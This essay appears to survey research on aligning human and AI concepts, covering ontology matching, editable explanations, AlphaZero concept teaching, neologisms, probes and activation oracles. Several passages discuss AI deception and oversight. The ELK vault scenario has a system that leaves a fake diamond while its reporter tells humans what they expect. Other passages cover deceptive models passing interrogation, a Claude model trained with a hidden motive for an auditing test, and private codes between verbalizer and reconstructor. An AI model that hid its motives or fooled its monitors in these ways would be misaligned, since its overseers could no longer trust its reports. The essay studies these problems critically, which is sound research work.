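The published figures imply that only about 12 in every 100 pairs that ALIN asked about there were correct. A user who errs 30 per cent of the time accepts about 8 of those 12, but also about 26 of the 88 wrong ones. Only about a quarter of the pairs this user accepts are therefore correct.

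Such a user might not notice the damage. Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues also score the results against the user's own answers, including the mistakes. By that measure, ALIN's conference score rises from 0.790 with a perfect user to 0.842 with the most careless one, while its true score falls to 0.574.

The simulated errors are random, whereas a real person's would probably follow a pattern. Someone who calls a mug full when it still has room for milk will do so every time. The track would count that as an error, but a description written for this person should follow their usage. The number of questions is another obstacle. LogMap had the simulated user judge 1,164 pairs of anatomical terms, far more than most people would tolerate from a household robot.

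### Language models as checkers

Language models can now answer many of these questions instead of a person. Lushnei and colleagues had LogMap pass only its uncertain matches to a model. They gave the model the two terms, a broader term for each and sometimes synonyms, and asked whether the two terms meant the same thing. In the 2025 anatomy test, LogMap's precision rose from 0.917 to 0.964 with a language model, while its recall fell slightly. Its F-score with the model was 0.899, between its scores with a perfect simulated user and with one who is wrong 10 per cent of the time.

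Silva, Revoredo and colleagues (2025), who develop ALIN, have ChatGPT judge the matches when no expert takes part, so ALIN's scores without a simulated user come from runs with ChatGPT in the user's place. On anatomy, ChatGPT did slightly better than a user who is wrong 10 per cent of the time. On the conference ontologies, it did worse than that user but better than one who is wrong 20 per cent of the time.

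Language models have also made some new matches possible. Agent-OM, which uses language models throughout, was the first program to find any matches between the French and Italian versions of two archaeological vocabularies, though its F-score was only 0.22.

Two problems remain in describing a robot to its owner. First, the question of whether "mug" and "cup" mean the same thing has no good yes-or-no answer, because "yes" would support false claims about teacups and "no" would discard a useful match. Second, a language model's answer reflects what words mean to people in general and may be wrong for this owner. A program would still have to ask the owner about the words that matter most, such as "full" or "fragile".

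### Repairing a concept in conversation

Alignment programs treat both vocabularies as fixed, but people often settle what a word means while they work. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2025) gives the example of a client who asks an AI system to make a poster more appealing to a five-year-old. The system adds bright colours and cartoons, but the client wanted bold shapes and less text.

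In their model, each collaborator interprets a concept for the task at hand, using the situation, their goals and what they already know. The resulting **conceptual frame** has several parts:

- the attributes that matter, such as colour or the amount of text
- the possible and preferred values of each attribute
- relations between attributes (larger type needs more spacing) and constraints on them
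- the goals, and how much weight each consideration gets
- a broader framing, such as a birthday invitation or a museum display

Misalignment is then a list of differences, one for each part, instead of a single score. For example, GPT-5 and the human expert in Yang and colleagues' study both defined a full mug by the same attribute, the amount in it, but gave that attribute different values. They could resolve this by agreeing on a level, but someone who judged fullness by weight would first have to agree with them on the attribute.

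A collaborator can repair a difference by adding information ("this will hang in a school hallway"), suggesting another way to think about the task ("imagine a children's museum") or changing the frame directly ("readability matters more than novelty"). The other collaborator may accept, refuse or propose something else, and both then check the result. They can stop once the remaining differences no longer affect the task. For example, a robot and its owner can ignore a disagreement about whether a bowl counts as a cup if the house has no bowls.

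In one worked example, a teacher uses an AI system to write quiz questions from a textbook, and the system picks unimportant details. The system would show the attributes it uses to judge importance, such as how often a name appears. The teacher would remove that attribute, ask what a student must understand to apply energy transfer to a new problem, and give more weight to causes.

This example proposes what might have helped but does not test it. Subramonyam and colleagues built it and two others from failures that earlier researchers had reported, and they say that the repairs may not work and that they may have misdiagnosed the failures. They also do not claim that the displayed frame accurately reports the model's internal state. A language model could list causes as its top priority and still choose questions by how often a name appears. Researchers could check behavioural faithfulness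 by changing one weight and seeing whether the questions change to match.

### Rewriting the explanation

In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested a system whose explanations people can change. A small neural network makes a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether somebody has a high income, from four or five attributes such as age and education. The explanation is a decision tree, a flowchart of tests such as "works more than 36 hours a week". If the user changes the tree, the system converts it into a neural network with the same logic, which replaces the original network.

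In the new network, pairs of artificial neurons represent the outcomes of each test. The next layer joins the tests along a path with "and", which it computes as max(0, p + q − 1), where p and q are 1 for true and 0 for false. The result is 1 only if both are true. The last layer joins the paths that lead to the same answer with "or".

The study had 43 participants from a university, in three groups. The 15 people in the read-only group could look at the tree but not change it. The 14 in the editable group wrote their own trees. The remaining 14 used a version called CoExplain, which also suggests improvements to the user's tree by retraining the network on data. Users can limit how much the suggestions differ from what they wrote.

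Every participant first saw a guideline tree as background knowledge for each of three tasks. Chen and colleagues deliberately took the guidelines from different data than the original network had learned from, splitting the income and heart-disease data by sex and the house-price data by the age of the house. Participants then predicted the AI's answers for 20 cases per task, first without the explanation on screen and then with it. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions without and with the explanation.

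| Task | Read-only | Editable | CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 66.6 → 77.1 | 80.6 → 87.5 | 81.4 → 91.9 |
| House price | 61.6 → 61.9 | 82.5 → 89.6 | 80.6 → 87.6 |
| Heart disease | 60.5 → 74.4 | 89.2 → 92.8 | 84.4 → 93.9 |

Both groups that could edit did significantly better than the read-only group (p < 0.0001) and did not differ significantly from each other. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the generation effect, the finding that people remember material better when they produce it themselves.

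But the groups were predicting different models. People in the editable group predicted a network built from rules they had just written. One of them said, "I know the rule well because I created it." The read-only group predicted a network that had learned from data unlike the guideline's. Measurements of the final models show how much they differed.

| Final model | Read-only | Editable | CoExplain |
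|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original network's kind of data (%) | 78.9 | 59.8 | 69.9 |
| Accuracy on the guideline's kind of data (%) | 49.5 | 71.4 | 75.7 |
| Edits needed to turn its tree into the guideline tree | 13.7 | 3.1 | 6.6 |

Editing clearly moved the model towards the user. The editable group's trees were about three edits from the guideline, compared with nearly fourteen for the read-only tree, and accuracy on the original kind of data fell by 19 points. (The differences in accuracy on the guideline's data were large, but the overall effect of the type of explanation on it was not statistically significant.)

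The evidence that editing also taught people something is weaker. Chen and colleagues write that the groups that could edit gained more from seeing the explanation, but their figures do not support this for the editable group, which gained less than the read-only group on income (6.9 points against 10.5) and heart disease (3.6 against 13.9). The editable group had most of its advantage before the explanation appeared, as one would expect of people who already knew their own rules.

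CoExplain offers better, though still weak, evidence of learning. Its users predicted about as well as the editable group, although their final trees were further from the guideline. One user came to accept that age mattered less than she had thought, after the system repeatedly gave it a low priority. But users accepted about 90 per cent of the system's edits, so they had seen and approved most of the changes they later had to predict.

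Researchers could separate the two effects by giving each read-only participant a tree that someone in the editable group wrote. If the writer still predicted that model better than the reader, writing the rules would itself have helped. They could also ask people who had edited a tree to predict the original network.

The trees matched their networks' answers about 97 per cent of the time, so anyone who followed a tree exactly should have scored close to that. The read-only group had the tree in front of them but scored only 61.9 per cent on house prices. Some may have found it hard to follow, but people may also set aside an accurate explanation if it conflicts with what they believe. One participant objected that extra bedrooms led to a lower price "when logically it should be high".

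Letting them rewrite it removes the conflict only by changing the model, and some models should not change. If the owner of the box-lifting robot replaced its weight rule with "lift small boxes", the owner could predict perfectly which boxes the robot would try to lift, but it still couldn't lift small boxes full of books.

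## Teaching people concepts they have no word for

The owner who replaced the robot's weight rule with "lift small boxes" could instead have learned to sort boxes by weight. That would be easy to teach, because the owner already knows the word "weight" and only needs a scale. Teaching is harder when a machine relies on a distinction that nobody has named, which may happen with systems that outperform every human expert. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach such distinctions to four of the world's best chess players.

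AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Its neural network estimates which moves in a position are promising and who is likely to win. The program then explores possible continuations with Monte Carlo tree search, the method Bramblett and colleagues used to plan their tests of agents.

### Finding a concept nobody has asked for

Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a direction in the network's activations, as TCAV does for stripes. But TCAV needs someone to supply pictures of stripes, so it can't find a concept that nobody has thought of. The researchers instead compared the line of play AlphaZero's search chose with lines it rejected. If a concept explains that choice, some pattern in the activations should be consistently stronger along the chosen line, or weaker if the plan is to prevent something.

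Let z⁺ₜ be the activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ the activations after t moves of a rejected one. The method looks for the vector v with the smallest sum of absolute values such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

Keeping the sum small pushes most entries of v to zero, which removes activations that have nothing to do with the plan. (Taken literally, a vector of nothing but zeros would satisfy the condition, so a working version has to demand some positive margin.)

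In an invented example with two activations and two steps, the preferred line gives (3, 1) and then (4, 1), and the rejected line gives (1, 2) and then (2, 3). The differences are (2, −1) and (2, −2). With a margin of 1, the smallest solution is v = (0.5, 0), whose dot product with each difference is exactly 1. The vector (0, −1) would also separate the lines, but the sum of its absolute values is twice as large.

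The real layers have 16,384 activations each. The researchers searched two layers in which positions from AlphaZero's games varied in more independent directions than positions from grandmasters' games. In one layer, the counts were 8,269 and 7,857. The raw positions showed no such difference (728 and 730), so the extra variety arises inside the network.

Most of the resulting vectors represent familiar ideas or apply to only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them for **teachability**. For each concept, they looked for a student, an earlier version of the network that agreed with the finished one on the best move in fewer than 20 per cent of the positions that exemplify the concept. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then trained the student on some of those positions and tested it on others. In the examples they show, the student improved more than when they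 trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This brief training achieved what had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of self-play training.

The researchers filtered for **novelty** by trying to rebuild each vector from the main directions in AlphaZero's games, and then from those in grandmasters' games. A concept passed if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error, however many were used. This removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had survived the first filter. Of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would survive the first filter and 17 or 18 would survive both.

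AlphaZero's network processed both sets of games, so the novelty score shows only that a pattern is more typical of AlphaZero's play than of grandmasters' play, as this network represents them. A grandmaster might know an idea well but rarely get the chance to use it.

### Four grandmasters

All four players had held a world championship title. Each worked on three or four concepts, with different concepts for each player. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles belonged together or named the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it was AlphaZero's move.

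| Player | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from 25 per cent correct to 47 per cent. One concept, on which a grandmaster went from none of four puzzles correct to two, shows how hard the puzzles were. In one of them, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a trade that players normally avoid. If the pawn had not advanced, the same sacrifice would have lost the game.

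Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because whole-number changes that fit this pattern would give at least about 0.3. The average gain would probably still be significant, but the evidence is weaker than the published error suggests. If the lessons had no effect, a split at least as uneven as eight rises to two falls would occur about 11 per cent of the time.

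A bigger problem is that the study had no comparison for the players like the one for the student network, which was also trained on random positions. The players may have just learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players at this level look for such moves anyway. They could have tested it by teaching some players one concept and giving them puzzles on another. With only four puzzles before the lessons and four after, differences in difficulty could also account for some of the changes. The researchers call the study a proof of concept.

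The players also never had to say which positions a concept applied to. Adding a concept to a person's vocabulary means giving them a new way to sort positions, and the players may have become better at predicting AlphaZero's moves without gaining one.

### The case for new words

Schut and colleagues themselves found it hard to put the concepts into words. They describe the concept in the bishop puzzle roughly as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term aims, a description that would fit many games. They write that any description in ordinary language will resemble existing ideas, and that a truly new concept may need a new term.

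Hewitt and colleagues turn this into a general argument, which assumes rather than proves that people and machines divide up the world differently. The evidence from chess is mixed. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between human concepts and the network's representations, although AlphaZero was trained without human games. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different chess model of grandmaster strength and found that its early layers encoded human concepts with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but its deeper layers with only 50 to 65 per cent. So the overlap is large but may shrink in the layers closest to the choice of move.

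The next premise is that better models won't close the gap. Models have shared more human concepts as they have approached human ability, but Hewitt and colleagues expect models that surpass people to share fewer. Their example is the 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised experts and may have rested on a general idea that people still don't understand.

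Hewitt and colleagues also argue that explanations need the right amount of detail. A complete record of a network's arithmetic is too detailed to use, while "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material for a positional advantage" is too vague to predict a move. Words that last tend to fall in between, because people drop those that are too specific to reuse or too general to be informative. The researchers conclude that people should coin new words, partly for this reason and partly because a familiar label such as "sentiment" can hide a difference.

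One objection is that people can describe new things by combining old words. That doesn't help someone who can sort boxes only by size and colour, but it does apply to chess. Any two arrangements of the pieces differ in something a player can state, such as which square a pawn is on, so a long enough list of these details could specify exactly where AlphaZero's plan works, although nobody could use it.

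For chess, then, the reason to add new words is convenience. That is still a good reason, since a short word can also be combined with other words, as "house" is in "houseboat" and "courthouse". But it is a weaker claim than the paper's title, *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*.

### Giving a language model a new word

Hewitt and colleagues called a new word of this kind a **neologism** and proposed a way to add one to a language model. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the method in more detail in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers called an **embedding**. The researchers add an embedding for the new word and freeze the rest of the model. They then append a request containing the new word, such as "Give me a ___ answer", to many questions. Each question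 comes with one answer that has the intended quality and one that doesn't, and training adjusts the new embedding until the model favours the first kind. The model behaves exactly as before on any prompt without the new word.

A new word can stand for a human concept or for one of the model's own. In an early experiment, Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma, a small Google model, score several of its own answers to each question. They then trained a word on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, so that it would mean roughly "good, by Gemma's standards". Gemma wrote effusively when asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good in this sense, and refused to give a recipe when asked for one that was extremely *not* good. The average difference was smaller than these examples suggest, with scores of 3.8 out of 5 for requests for extremely good answers and 3.2 for requests for extremely *not*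 good ones.

A person can also ask the model what the new word means. After the researchers trained a word on wrong answers, Gemma described such answers as showing "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", although its training had included no descriptions of the word. To check such descriptions, Hewitt and colleagues put them into the prompt in place of the new word and measured how far the model's behaviour moved towards the training examples. Gemma's answers averaged 787 words without any request, and the examples of short answers averaged 90, so a description that reduced the average to about 438 would score 50 per cent.

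The longer descriptions came from a 12-question questionnaire, which Gemini, a stronger model, condensed into one instruction. Gemma also supplied one-word synonyms. The table shows what percentage of the gap each closed.

| Quality of the answers | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36 | 39 | 24 |
| Short | 105 | 110 | 58 |
| One sentence | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 5 |
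| Flattering | 103 | 100 | 33 |
| Refusing | 95 | 76 | 44 |
| Wrong | 103 | 127 | 24 |
| Average | 92 | 83 | 39 |

The average of 83 overstates how well the descriptions matched, because scores above 100 offset failures elsewhere. A score of 127 means that the description produced answers that were more wrong than the examples, so it is not a better match than 100. That description also included instructions for the model to reply with random strings of characters or a single arbitrary word, so it may have produced a different kind of wrong answer from the one the new word stands for. The test would not detect this.

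Gemini's role makes it harder to assess Gemma's self-knowledge about its own words. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini's description of "like" may have been based on how often the word appeared in Gemma's replies. If so, the description is useful, but it isn't self-knowledge because it came from outside observation of Gemma's behaviour.

### Synonyms that only work on machines

Some of the synonyms worked on the model but made little sense to people. In an informal experiment, the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of a new word trained to produce one-sentence answers, and one of its suggestions was "lack". When they added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions, the average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer from Gemini-2.5-Flash, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words **machine-only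 synonyms**. A person told that the new word meant "lack" would probably expect answers with something missing rather than short ones.

It is less clear how much these synonyms reveal about what the model learned. Each new embedding starts as a copy of an existing word's. The embedding for short answers started as "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". The one for frequent use of "like" started as "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". Both lists look like synonyms of the starting word. Still, "precise" closed 48 per cent of the gap for short answers. Gemma may treat precision as a reason to be brief, or almost any odd adjective in that sentence may shorten its answers. The figures for "lack" compare it only with no added request, so trying a few dozen unrelated words in its place would help show which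 explanation is right.

The new words are more impressive when no ordinary word would do. The researchers trained one new word to mean "more probable, according to Gemini, than a reference answer". Gemma's answers met this standard 67 per cent of the time with the new word and 28 per cent when the prompt contained five examples instead. When the researchers also asked for short answers with more numbers, the combined score was 0.48 with new words and 0.39 with examples. People can therefore request something they couldn't easily describe, but the experiment doesn't show that anyone could recognise a "more probable" answer when reading it.

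For simpler qualities, plain English instructions can work as well as new words, or better. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) compared the two on another small model, Mistral 7B. For short answers, both closed about 95 per cent of the gap. For answers suited to schoolchildren, the new word closed 69 per cent and the instruction 86 per cent. When both new words were used together, they closed only 23 per cent of the gap for child-friendliness. When asked to describe the child-friendly word, the model sometimes produced made-up words, such as "Poornessily", which Park and colleagues suspect were failed attempts to write the new word.

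In a pilot study on two small models, Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, tested whether a model could use a new word as a name, for example by recognising which answers had the quality it stood for. The models failed in 11 of 12 cases when the word was trained only through requests of the form "Give me a ___ answer", but passed in 17 of 18 runs when it was also trained through questions about naming, recognising and comparing examples. A model can follow a word as an instruction without being able to tell when it applies, which is a reason to doubt the model's own account of the word.

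Their main purpose was almost the opposite of building a shared vocabulary. They tie an undesired behaviour to a new word during training and then delete the word, so that users can't trigger the behaviour by typing it. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) instead examines whether new words can give a model skills that combine with those it already has, again without changing its weights. In both cases the word is for the model, and a person would still need to be taught what it means.

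### A model that models its listener

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that the language model do the teaching. In **agentic interpretability**, a model helps a person understand it over several turns of conversation, while keeping track of what they know and where they are confused. It also takes the initiative, for example by clarifying something before the person asks. Kim and colleagues contrast this with "inspective" methods, which examine a model's internal parts.

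One of their examples is an imaginary AlphaZero that can talk. It might find that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It could then introduce a concept under a new name, super_chess_37, set puzzles just beyond what the player can do alone, and answer questions. The grandmasters in the real study could not question AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against it to see why those moves fail.

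This is the most personal kind of explanation in this area, and so far it is a proposal. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a conversation may miss important behaviour because it covers only what comes up in it. They therefore consider inspective methods a better fit for high-stakes safety work, especially if a model may be deceptive. They suggest that researchers could question a model while altering its internal workings, since a deceptive model would have to keep its answers consistent with what the researchers can see. That might expose some lies, but a model that passed could still be deceptive.

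An honest model can mislead people too, because models often can't accurately explain their own behaviour. Claude's description of carrying the 1 would teach a student arithmetic very well, but it would also give them a false idea of how Claude adds. Adapting the lesson to the student could make the false idea more convincing. Kim and colleagues also warn that a model's picture of its user may change its behaviour in subtle and unwanted ways. If so, the student would be learning about a slightly different system from the one other people use.

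Testing such a teacher is difficult because each learner's replies shape the lesson, so no two people receive the same one. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as stand-ins for learners during development. Hong and Roth's results are a reason for caution, since the models in their study were poor substitutes for human readers.

Kim and colleagues recommend testing whether real learners can predict how the machine would classify new cases. That test would also have suited the grandmasters. A position fits one of AlphaZero's concepts if the inequalities hold for it, so the researchers could have mixed new positions that fit with others that don't and asked the players to separate them.

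## Putting a model's internal knowledge into human terms

Schut and colleagues could mark a grandmaster's answers because they knew which moves AlphaZero preferred. Marking is harder when a machine answers questions about something people can't see. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, explores this difficulty with a thought experiment about a vault.

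The vault holds a diamond, and an AI system operates the machinery that protects it, often through sequences of actions too complicated for people to follow. The system relies on a **predictor**, a model trained to predict what the camera will show next, given the footage so far and a planned sequence of actions. People judge how good the predicted footage looks, and the system chooses its actions accordingly. But a plan that ends with a convincing fake on the pedestal looks as good as one that keeps the diamond safe.

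The predictor must account for the fake, or it could not predict the footage so accurately, so Christiano and colleagues want to ask it whether the diamond is still there. They add a second component, the **reporter**, which reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary words. People train the reporter on scenes simple enough that they are sure of the right answers, and hope that it will also answer truthfully about harder scenes.

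### Two reporters with the same marks

Training could produce either of two reporters. The **direct translator** converts the predictor's internal state into human concepts and uses them to answer questions. For example, the predictor might track what is at every point in space, while a person only distinguishes "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The translator finds the diamond's position and checks which of these descriptions covers it. This translation is an abstraction function like the ones Verma and colleagues used, except that training has to discover it.

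The **human simulator** takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor and works out what a person who saw them would believe. The table shows how each would answer "Is the diamond in the vault?"

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
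| A thief leaves a perfect fake | A diamond | No | Yes |

People can reliably label only the first two cases, and both reporters get those right. If people sometimes mislabel a scene, training even favours the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

One could add cases of the third kind in which somebody knows the truth. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the others, and then label the tricks correctly. This would catch a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates an ideally careful observer, who checks for every trick a person could think of. That reporter would pass the training and still miss an attack that exploits a property of transistors nobody understands.

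### When the honest answer is harder to learn

Christiano and colleagues consider several ways of steering training towards the direct translator, including penalising complex reporters. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason about the world, whereas the translator needs only a rule for each human concept. If the translator is simpler, the penalty should favour it.

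Their counterexample is a predictor whose concepts are very different from ours. The human simulator's complexity depends only on how people think, not on the predictor, while the translator's complexity grows as the predictor's concepts diverge from ours. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the simulator takes 1,000 lines of code. If the predictor represents solid objects, a translator for "the diamond is in the vault" might take 10 lines. If the predictor represents only atoms, the translator also has to specify which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond and which as a vault, and that might take 5,000 lines. A penalty on complexity would then favour the simulator.

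Christiano and colleagues use a similar physics example but don't consider it very likely. They worry more about a messy mismatch, in which the predictor's concepts are neither more detailed nor more general than human ones and have no short explanation. Their worst-case argument shows that the penalty can fail, but not that it would fail for any particular system. They say they do not know which reporter ordinary training would find.

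The Alignment Research Center then offered prizes for better ideas. Its *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters that are sensitive to what is really happening. The proposal compares two worlds with identical footage, one in which the diamond is safe and one in which a thief has hacked the camera. The human simulator must give the same answer in both, while the direct translator can give different answers. But a reporter whose answers changed with the weather outside the vault would also be sensitive to something the camera doesn't show, so the reward would have to depend on the differences that matter.

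The centre's follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, tries to distinguish a safe diamond from a tampered camera by looking for unusual computation. Normally the predictor predicts an image of a diamond because there is one in the vault. If somebody has altered the camera's signal to show a diamond, the predictor should reach the same prediction through a different computation. Detecting this difference would not require translating the computation into human concepts, so the owner would get an alarm without an explanation. A new and harmless way of protecting the diamond might also set off the alarm.

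### Knowing whether the answer will be right

Some of a model's internal knowledge is easier to check than the location of a diamond. For example, researchers can look in a language model's activations for signs that it is about to answer a question correctly, then compare those signs with an answer key.

Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, did this with six open models. They recorded each model's activations after it had read a question but before it wrote anything. They then averaged the activations over the questions it went on to answer correctly, and separately over the ones it got wrong. If w is the first average minus the second, and m is the midpoint between them, a new question with activations h gets the score

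score = (h − m) · w / |w|.

In an invented example with two activations, the averages are (4, 3) for right answers and (1, −1) for wrong ones. Their difference is w = (3, 4), which has length 5, and their midpoint is m = (2.5, 1). Subtracting m from a question's activations of (3.5, 3) leaves (1, 2), so the question scores (1 × 3 + 2 × 4) / 5 = 2.2, well on the side of the right answers. Researchers call a simple detector of this kind a **probe**.

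The researchers trained the probes on general trivia and tested them on other subjects. They compared the probes with a classifier that saw only the text of the question and with the confidence each model stated when asked. The table shows how often each method gave a higher score to a question the model would answer correctly than to one it would answer wrongly. The figures are percentages averaged over the six models, and guessing would give 50.

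| Questions | Probe | Question text | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 78 | 81 | 57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 75 | 66 | 58 |
| Which country a city is in | 84 | 68 | 63 |
| Simple sums | 83 | 44 | 61 |
| Olympic gold medals | 66 | 61 | 55 |
| School maths word problems | 56 | 57 | 54 |

The text classifier was slightly better than the probe on trivia, but what it had learned did not carry over well to other subjects. The probe's signal carried over to all of them except the word problems, where no method did much better than guessing. The models' stated confidence was mostly a poor guide, so their activations held information about their reliability that users could not get by asking. The exception was the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, whose stated confidence on simple sums scored 91, against about 84 for the probe.

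The highest and lowest scores suggest that the probe measures something like confidence. Questions that a model answered with "I don't know" had some of the lowest scores. One of the highest-scoring wrong answers was a near miss, in which Mistral 7B gave A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882.

It is less clear that a model has a single internal signal that predicts whether its answer will be right. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained separate probes on the smaller subjects, the probes' directions were mostly perpendicular to each other. The researchers conclude that some probes had learned patterns specific to their subject. A user who relied on such a probe for a new subject might get no useful warning of wrong answers.

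### A boundary without a name

The activations may still contain information about mathematics, despite the failure on word problems. *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, which found that models represent difficulty differently from people, trained its probes directly on mathematics and got considerably better results. For one small model, the probe ranked 84 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 64 per cent for a classifier based on the words in the problem.

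On programming tasks, the word-based classifier did almost as well as the probes. For two small coding models, it ranked about 85 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with about 90 for the probes. Much of the difference between programming tasks a model can and cannot do may therefore be describable in words that already appear in the task. In mathematics, more of the difference seems to depend on distinctions inside the model that do not show in the wording.

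A probe can locate such a boundary without describing it. The user learns that a problem is probably too hard for the model, but not why, and so has to run the probe again on the next problem. Software can use the result without an explanation. The researchers used probes to choose which of several models should answer each problem. On a standard set of maths problems, this matched the best single model's accuracy of 92 per cent at about 70 per cent lower cost.

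The same activations can also be used to predict how hard people find a problem, and they predict this better than the model's own success. On about 3,000 competition problems, the probes' estimates correlated at 0.83 to 0.87 with human difficulty but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's success rate. This resembles Christiano and colleagues' concern that it might be easier to learn what people believe than what the model knows. The comparison is loose, though, because these probes had separate labels for human difficulty and model success. Noise may also explain some of the gap, since the researchers estimated one model's success rate from only five attempts per problem.

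That model was GPT-OSS-20B, which can be set to reason for a short or long time before answering. With more reasoning, its accuracy on mathematics rose from 86.6 to 92.0 per cent, but the share of pairs that the probe ranked correctly fell from 78 to 64 per cent. One of the three test sets behind these averages has only 30 questions, and the model got 28 of them right at the highest setting, so the 64 per cent figure depends heavily on two mistakes. However, the probe's correlation with the success rate also fell on the competition problems, from 0.58 to 0.40.

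A more flexible probe recovered 76 per cent of the loss in ranking, but predicted success rates even worse than the simple one. Perhaps less of the outcome is settled before a model starts writing when it reasons for longer. The length of the reasoning cannot replace a probe, because GPT-OSS-20B wrote more about problems that people find hard, including ones it could solve reliably.

*Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) forecasts the activations a model will have while it writes its answer, then applies probes to the forecast. This predicted the model's behaviour better than probes on the prompt alone in all four groups of behaviours, though some of the gains were small.

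### Asking a second model to read the first

A probe can answer only the question it was trained on. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer any question about them in words. This is a working version of the reporter from the vault example, and it learns in a similar way, from questions whose answers the researchers already know. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) trains an oracle for a 27-billion-parameter model on about a million examples, including questions about the model's hidden instructions and the text surrounding the activations.

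The researchers first had to correct earlier code that collected activations one position too late or too early. An oracle would presumably still answer fluently if it were given the wrong activations, so its fluency is not evidence that it is working.

Researchers can test an oracle by training a model to play a guessing game without revealing a secret word, then checking whether the oracle can identify the word. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) used this game to study oracles given further training on the activations of such models. The extra training can give an oracle blind spots for particular concepts, which is a serious fault in a tool for finding hidden information.

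### Text that a machine can turn back into numbers

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train a system to translate a model's activations into text without example translations to learn from. They make two copies of the model. The first, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a passage of text. The second, the reconstructor, receives only that text and tries to recover the activation. Training rewards both copies when the recovered activation is close to the original.

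The reward ensures that the text carries information, but not that the words mean what a reader thinks they mean. If the verbalizer wrote "cat" whenever an activation represented a dog, the reconstructor could learn to reconstruct the dog activation from "cat", and the pair would still earn the full reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the training explicitly rewards faithful or readable text, but they found that the text became more informative as training went on. For example, it revealed a user's occupation when the conversation gave enough clues.

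There is experimental evidence that such a private code can develop. Training begins with Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking, which give the verbalizer a starting style. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* replaced these guesses with implausible ones for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The resulting system recovered the activations nearly as well as a normal one, although 99.3 per cent of its statements were implausible. A good reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence that the text is true. Less drastic changes to the guesses did less harm, and the system was partly resistant to irrelevant statements.

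Better evidence comes from cases in which researchers know the answer. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to have a hidden motive. The motive produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. An automated auditor had to find the motive without seeing the training data. With the translated activations, it succeeded only 12 to 15 per cent of the time, but without them it succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even when it had other tools for examining the model.

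The translations also contain plain mistakes. One described a passage as including the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which it did not. A reader can catch such an error by checking the passage, but there is no passage to check when a translation describes the model's reasoning. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes that recur across many translations and try to confirm them by other methods.

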